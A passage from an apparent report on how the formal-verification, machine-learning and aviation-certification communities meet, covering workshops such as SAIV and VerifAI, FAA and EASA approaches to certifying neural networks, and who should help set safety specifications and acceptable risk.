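SAIV has done the most to build a lasting field. It has met every year since 2018, though its name has changed. It publishes peer-reviewed proceedings, and VNN-COMP gives participants common problems to work on. At the 2025 meeting, three committee members reviewed each submission, and more than 20 posters let people take part without a full paper.

The machine-learning workshops leave less of a permanent record. VerifAI treats accepted papers as *non-archival*, meaning that their authors can still publish them at a main conference. This suits researchers whose careers depend on such conferences, and a special track for two-page papers helps beginners. But without proceedings, a workshop's record depends on somebody maintaining its website. VerifAI's organisers chose to hold a second workshop, and its website lists SAIV and the ICML series among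 related venues.

Several other meetings may not be repeated. VeriLearn, a workshop at the 2023 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Kraków, covered the limits of verification and what other safeguards, such as accountability, should supplement it. No second edition seems to have followed. It is too early to say whether AIPV will continue.

Some organisers have tried to make it easier for newcomers to take part. AIPV's organisers checked each submission only briefly, for relevance and clarity, to encourage participation. In January 2026, the large AI conference AAAI hosted a workshop on formal methods in Singapore. Its call for papers (P-AI-FM, 2025) invited recent work from the main conferences in both fields, and even papers that AAAI had rejected, if they were submitted with their reviews. Izsak's *Call for Applications* (2025) offered free workshop registration to final-year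 doctoral students, recent graduates and postdoctoral researchers.

In the same season, Ruchkin (2025), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable with Testing and Formal Verification*, announced another AAAI event to unite the communities, this one on robots and self-driving vehicles. It brought the number of 2026 events with much the same purpose, including VerifAI and AIPV, to four. Each can introduce people to one another, but a researcher with a limited travel budget will attend only some of them, and the number of events suggests that the communities are still divided. In the abstract of *Formal Methods for Machine Learning*, a talk in Slovakia, the formal-methods researcher Caterina Urban says that much of the work on verifying machine learning has involved "minimal dialogue" with machine-learning researchers, and that they often underrate it.

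The published programmes support this complaint and suggest that the gap may have widened. Of the 37 members of SAIV's 2024 programme committee, nine appear as speakers or co-authors in the programme of the 2022 ICML workshop, but only three appear among the authors at VerifAI in 2025 or 2026. This is a rough measure, since some co-authors may not have attended and programmes don't list the audience. The most likely explanation is the change of subject. VerifAI is now largely about language models writing code, so people who build verifiers for neural networks have less reason to attend.

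More encouragingly, some people have taken part in more than one of these events. Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT, one of VerifAI's organisers in 2026, gave the keynote at SAIV three months later. A team from the company Axiomatic AI had a paper at VerifAI in April and gave a talk about an automated theorem prover at AIPV in May, according to FM 2026 (2026). FMCAD, a long-running conference on formal methods in hardware and software design, has also accepted papers on both neural-network verification and AI-assisted reasoning (FMCAD, 2026). Once a main conference regularly accepts such work, researchers can keep presenting it even if a workshop ends.

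Contact between all three groups still depends on a few individuals. Singh spoke at the first ICML workshop, served on SAIV's committee, had papers at both VerifAI workshops and addressed the Guaranteed Safe AI seminar. Clark Barrett, a co-creator of Reluplex, also served on SAIV's committee, co-wrote a paper at the first ICML workshop and sits on CSLib's steering committee. He spoke to the seminar too, and its page *When AI met AR* lists 58 participants for his talk, more than twice the usual number, though that may include people who only registered.

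## Who should take part

Most people who attend several of these meetings build verifiers, write proofs or study the risks of AI. They can establish whether a guarantee is valid, but whether it is worth having depends partly on what other people know, such as how pilots respond to advice, and partly on how much risk the public will accept.

### Knowledge and authority

A guarantee specifies a system, the inputs it covers, a property, some assumptions, a degree of certainty and a checker. Take a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to a pilot. No single profession could fill in all six parts:

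| Part | Who can best supply it | What they would contribute |
|---|---|---|
| System | Its developers | The design, the weights and the source of the training data |
| Inputs | Pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers | Which combinations of weight, wind and traffic occur |
| Property | Aviation experts and the people affected | What makes a recommendation good or bad |
| Assumptions | Engineers who build the aircraft and its computers | How accurate the sensors are and how the chip rounds |
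| Certainty | Regulators, on the public's behalf | How rare a bad recommendation has to be |
| Checker | Formal-methods researchers | Whether the proof is valid and who else can check it |

Operators should take part because they often know which inputs can occur. If an aircraft's network has five inputs and engineers divide each into ten bands, there are 100,000 combinations. Some never occur; for example, a heavily loaded aircraft cannot reach the highest altitudes. Others are rare but important. The training data alone cannot show whether a missing combination is impossible or just rare, but an experienced pilot often knows.

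Pilots can also spot a bad property. Suppose the developers prove that following the network's recommendation never uses over 0.5 per cent more fuel than flying at the best altitude. When two altitudes are almost equally good, the network could satisfy this property and still switch between them every minute, and each change would mean another call to air traffic control. A pilot would see at once that the specification must also limit how often the advice changes.

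Deciding how much risk is acceptable takes more than knowledge. A system that kills two people every year and one that kills 200 people once a century both kill two people a year on average, but the public may not regard them as equally bad. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could state its limits as a *societal risk curve*, which sets a maximum frequency for accidents of each size. Engineers can calculate whether a system stays below the curve, but they have no special right to decide where the curve should be.

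### A neural network in the cockpit

Aviation authorities have had to assign these roles in practice. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, compare the American and European approaches in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts with individual applications and expects general standards to follow, while the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) writes general guidance first.

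Collins gave the FAA a low-risk case to start with. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests altitudes to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. Aviation software has an assurance level from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (failure has no effect on safety). This function is level D because the pilot makes the decision.

Collins, the developer, described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. Collins and the FAA, the regulator, then agreed on what evidence would show that the network met the rules. Collins therefore supplied the system, the inputs and the property, and the FAA had to accept the evidence as sufficient. The FAA also holds designers and developers accountable for what an AI system does. Its first approvals will cover only networks that stop learning before they enter service.

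The agreement had to cover new kinds of evidence because code coverage, a standard measure of software testing, fails on neural networks. Testers normally check that their tests have run every part of the code. But as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, every input exercises all of a network's units to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage while showing almost nothing.

EASA's approach is *learning assurance*, which means planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process until the network meets its requirements. The applicant has to test the network on independent data and quantify how well it will generalise. According to Stefani (2026), the applicant also has to demonstrate that the description of the operating conditions is complete. This makes the developer responsible for the inputs, the part of the guarantee that operators know best.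 Quantifying generalisation is also hard with theory alone, since the simplest bounds are useless for large networks, so applicants will probably have to rely mostly on fresh tests.

EASA will not at first accept learned components at levels A or B. The draft industry standard also stops at level C, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which are writing the standard.

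These limits fall close to the point where testing alone stops being practical. For large airliners, engineers usually aim for no more than one "major" failure, the kind associated with level C, in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours without a failure would support that figure, and 100 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would log that many in a year. For the catastrophic failures associated with level A, the target is one in a billion hours, which would take far more flying than testing can cover. Proof would be most valuable at the levels where regulators do not yet accept learned components. If the collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex checked had to meet level A or B, the proofs would not make them eligible.

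The rules are unfinished. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee, formed in 2019, hoped to publish its standard in June 2026, but the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists a draft, now due at the end of December. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It planned a second proposal for 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance on aircraft operations with no person present and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

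Formal-methods specialists have a place in this work. In a video that EUROCAE announced in *AI in Aviation* (2025), engineers from Boeing and Collins covered several topics, including how the draft standard uses formal methods. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) adds that an AI tool may not need approval if people or programs fully and independently verify everything it produces. This principle could help formal-methods specialists. By that reasoning, an AI system that writes proofs would not need approval if a separate, trusted program checked every proof.

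The place of pilots is less certain. The first issue of the draft standard leaves out *human factors*, the study of how people use and misuse equipment, and a separate report on the subject is also still a draft. Yet the altitude network is low-risk only because a pilot decides whether to follow its recommendations. Suppose it gives a bad recommendation on one flight in 10,000 and pilots catch nine out of ten. Pilots then miss a bad recommendation on one flight in 100,000. If they come to trust the network and catch only half, that rises to one flight in 20,000, although the network and any proof about it are unchanged. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

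Passengers have even less of a role. EASA counts "societal acceptance" among the themes of its framework, but the respondents to the ethics survey it cites were aviation professionals. EASA's rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, provides for public consultation, so passengers can comment on a draft. But someone has to tell them that the draft exists and explain what it would change.

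### Which communities the published plans include

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop held in Philadelphia that February, divides work on safe AI among four communities. Specialists in human–AI interaction would find out what guarantees people need, machine-learning theorists would design new learning methods, developers of large models would build in safety and defences, and formal-methods researchers would check the results.

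All four are research communities. They cover the system and the checker well, but patients and passengers would be represented by people who study them. Operators and regulators are not included, although the participants discussed existing safety standards. One of the participants' examples shows why this matters. A robot that spills water in a laboratory is a nuisance, but the same spill can be dangerous in the home of somebody who needs assistance, and that person knows where it would do harm.

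The report argues that governments should fund this research because safety is hard to profit from, so companies give it less attention. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since put considerable effort into proofs about software, which weakens the argument as it applies to ordinary bugs. It still applies to harms to people who are not a company's customers.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, focused on the divide between machine learning and safety engineering, and found that the two communities differ in their methods, standards and cultures. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, George Pappas, who chaired the study, says that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 per cent accuracy, while safety engineers want an error rate of one in a billion.

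The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of photographs, while the second, in aviation, is normally a rate per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a classifier that is 97 per cent accurate would mislabel about 3,240 of them. Most of those errors might be harmless if the next image corrects them or a radar catches the obstacle. Working out how many are dangerous requires somebody who understands the whole vehicle, which supports the National Academies' main point, that a new engineering discipline should combine the two fields.

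The presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE shows the same divide. One line treats a trained model as ordinary software, which is either correct or incorrect. Another equates machine-learning safety with performance above a threshold, which allows some errors. A developer whose network is right 99.9 per cent of the time would want to know which line applies.

To bring machine-learning researchers together with specialists in particular industries, the National Academies recommend "bridge conferences", better training for regulators and new courses. They also want an independent, publicly funded body to publish safety results, as existing programmes do for crash tests. A committee of experts would keep changing the test scenarios so that developers could not design for them. Critics of VNN-COMP also worry about developers designing for the tests.

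### Letting the public set the risk

Dalrymple and colleagues go further than either report by calling for the public to deliberate about the acceptable risk. But they qualify this with "ideally" in their definition of a Guaranteed Safe AI system, so a developer could choose the criteria alone and still meet the definition. They also don't specify who should deliberate or how participants should reach a decision.

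ARIA has made this a research question. Ammann wants methods that let varied groups discuss risks and specifications, and "quantitative bargaining solutions" for combining their preferences. A well-known solution of this kind, by the mathematician John Nash, is the option that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, with each side's gain measured against what it would have if the talks failed.

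Suppose a company wants to fly delivery drones, steered by a learned system, over a town. The company's gain is n, the number of flights a day. Residents value some deliveries but dislike the noise and danger, so their gain is 60n − n², which is greatest at 30 flights and falls to zero at 60. If no agreement means no flights, Nash's solution maximises

n × (60n − n²)

The answer is 40 flights a day. But if the law already lets the company make 50 flights without asking anyone, the answer is 50, because any change would leave one side worse off. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the result depends on who had the right to refuse.

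A method like this can make a compromise explicit, but someone still has to decide who takes part in the bargaining and what happens if it fails. The method also requires each side's preferences to be expressed as numbers. Ammann acknowledges that information about preferences is often incomplete and includes that problem in the research.

Ammann also asks what would make people accept a proof they did not produce. A proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". A regulator needs good reason to believe the proof concerns the product in question, and a company may want to show the proof is valid without revealing its design. FlashProve does something similar for replies from a language model. For an aircraft network, a regulator might accept a certificate, a trusted checker and a way to confirm which weights are on board. A passenger is more likely to rely on the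 regulator, so the guarantee's credibility depends partly on the regulator's independence.

### Specialists first or everyone together

The narrow view is that specialists should make the methods work before inviting everybody else. Passengers can't help tighten the bounds on a ReLU, and explaining what a ReLU is would take meeting time away from that work. Wide consultation is also slow. SAE's first ballot on the aviation standard produced about 1,800 comments. Answering them at 15 minutes each would take one person 450 hours, or about 11 working weeks. Some properties are also uncontroversial enough not to need public consultation, such as Anthropic's proof that an image decoder never writes outside its memory.

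The case for wide participation is that a specification written without the people it affects will often describe the wrong thing, and a faster verifier doesn't fix that. For example, the altitude network that keeps changing its advice would pass every proof about fuel. Early technical choices also limit which properties people can specify later, as the old version of VNN-LIB did for the aircraft taxiing benchmark. If pilots join only after ten years of such choices, there may be no verifier that can handle the property they want.

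Specialists reasonably reply that engineers can correct a specification and run the verifier again. Even an ideal specification proves nothing without a verifier. The aviation committee made its task manageable by limiting the first issue to networks that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed, leaving reinforcement learning for the second.

Supporters of wide participation can answer that people often postpone the parts of a problem that concern other people. The aviation committee left human factors for later. The National Academies called the role of the human an important dimension of safety but put it outside the scope of their study. Dalrymple and colleagues concentrate on the technical side. Each decision was reasonable, but these three major efforts have left much the same gap.

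The case for including people other than specialists is more convincing when a property trades one person's interests against another's. Memory safety involves little conflict of this kind, so specialists can work on it alone. A rule about how hard an automated car may brake involves more, because harder braking protects a pedestrian but endangers the driver behind. Pedestrians and drivers should have a say before anybody writes that rule, and again when a verifier finds cases that nobody had considered, but they don't need to attend technical sessions on methods such as branch-and-bound.

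The timing of a regulator's involvement matters for similar reasons. The National Academies point out that the FAA usually joins early in the development of a new aircraft system, while the American road-safety regulator more often joins near the end. If a regulator objects to a property early, the developer might spend a few days rewriting it, but a late objection can invalidate finished proofs and the design built around them.

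### Who attends now

Published lists give a rough picture of who takes part:

| Group | People listed | Universities | Companies, institutes and non-profits | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Science of Safe AI* workshop, 2025, participants | 77 | 69 | 2 | 6 |
| National Academies committee, 2025 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| AViD, May 2026, speakers and discussion leaders | 11 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Software Verification in Lean, November 2026, speakers | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
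| EUROCAE's AI group, officers | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The six government participants all worked for the National Science Foundation, which funds research. None of the 109 entries is for a regulator, an airline, a hospital or a consumer group. AIPV's organisers also came from universities and a national academy.

The lists leave out most of the audience, including nearly everyone at AViD, whose organisers named only some of the speakers in their report. Company employees hold most of the offices on the aviation committee, but the committee says that its contributors also include authorities and universities.

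Regulators and operators meet to discuss AI, but mostly at their own events. EASA's AI Days in August 2025 drew nearly 200 aviation professionals to Cologne, according to Airport Industry-News' *EASA Releases Research Survey on AI Ethics in Aviation*. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE presented their draft standard at an FAA technical meeting on AI. People who know what pilots need therefore often meet separately from those who know what verifiers can prove. Darren Cofer of Collins is one of the few visible links between the two groups. He has worked on both the altitude network's route to approval and formal methods for the draft standard.

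For *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026), RAND spoke to a somewhat wider group of more than two dozen experts from universities, industry and government. They specialised in machine learning, cybersecurity, high-assurance software and national security policy. RAND does not list experience running a power grid or a water system among the kinds of expertise it sought, though some of the experts may have had it.

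### Invitations, travel and money

Organisers often limit attendance to keep a technical discussion useful. The Philadelphia workshop brought together researchers already funded by the National Science Foundation and some invited specialists. The hosts of the November Software Verification in Lean meeting at Stanford had to approve each registration. A small group of experts can get further in a day than a large mixed audience, but hosts tend to choose people they already know.

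Written consultation is more open. EUROCAE let non-members register to comment on the draft aviation standard, as *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) explains, and EASA gave everyone ten weeks to respond to its June guidance. But reading a technical standard and writing useful comments takes days. Large companies can pay somebody to do it, while a retired pilot or a passenger group has to find the time.

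Travel is another barrier. In 2026, someone following the subject could have gone to Singapore in January, Paris in April, San Francisco and Tokyo in May, Lisbon in July, Cologne in September and Stanford in November. Dates can also clash, even for officials. EASA invited Asian and Pacific regulators to AI Days through a paper for their own conference, but AI Days ran on 8–10 September and their conference, in Kuala Lumpur, ran on 7–11 September. They could still join AI Days online. Online access costs little and should be routine. Employers usually cover researchers' time, but organisers who want pilots or patients to contribute for several days may have to pay them.

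Companies have to take part because they know how their systems work, but they also have interests to protect. Employees of Airbus and Thales chair the group writing the European version of the standard, which those companies may later have to meet. The companies therefore have a reason to prefer rules they can satisfy cheaply, but they also have a reason to keep accidents rare, and the draft's limit at level C is not lenient. The best safeguard is a regulator with enough expertise of its own to decide whether the standard is acceptable. EASA advises regulators to work out what skills and access they would need, and to set up groups that combine safety, data, legal and human-factors expertise.

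Charitable funding can also narrow a field. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the National Academies' study and helped fund the research programme behind the Philadelphia workshop. Pappas chaired the study and attended the workshop. Both reports call for more interdisciplinary research, but these connections make their agreement weaker evidence than it would be from two unconnected groups. Neither connection suggests that the conclusions are wrong, and the National Academies had outside reviewers check their report.

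### Short meetings with a task

In August 2026, RAND proposed that people from several sectors meet in cycles of four to six weeks to examine what AI can currently do to find faults in software and to review the results of existing programmes. They would then write concrete guidance for infrastructure operators who want to assess their own systems.

At that pace, organisers could complete eight to 13 cycles a year, while SAIV meets once a year and the aviation standard has taken seven years. Frequent meetings suit a subject whose tools change every few months. Operators also have a reason to attend if the meetings must produce guidance, which a programme of research talks may not give them.

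The proposal has no results yet, and its speed has drawbacks. A large electricity company can spare an engineer every six weeks, but a small water utility may have only one person who understands its software. Four weeks is also too short to consult the public properly. That matters less for cybersecurity, where nearly everybody agrees that intruders should be kept out, than it would for a decision about how many deaths are acceptable.

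The format could be adapted for choosing properties. For the altitude network, pilots and controllers could spend the first cycle describing recommendations they would consider bad. In the second, formal-methods researchers could turn those descriptions into properties and run a verifier. In the third, the pilots could say which counterexamples matter. Like TiCoder's users, they would judge examples, so they would not have to learn the notation. Three six-week cycles would take 18 weeks, slightly less than one round of VNN-COMP.
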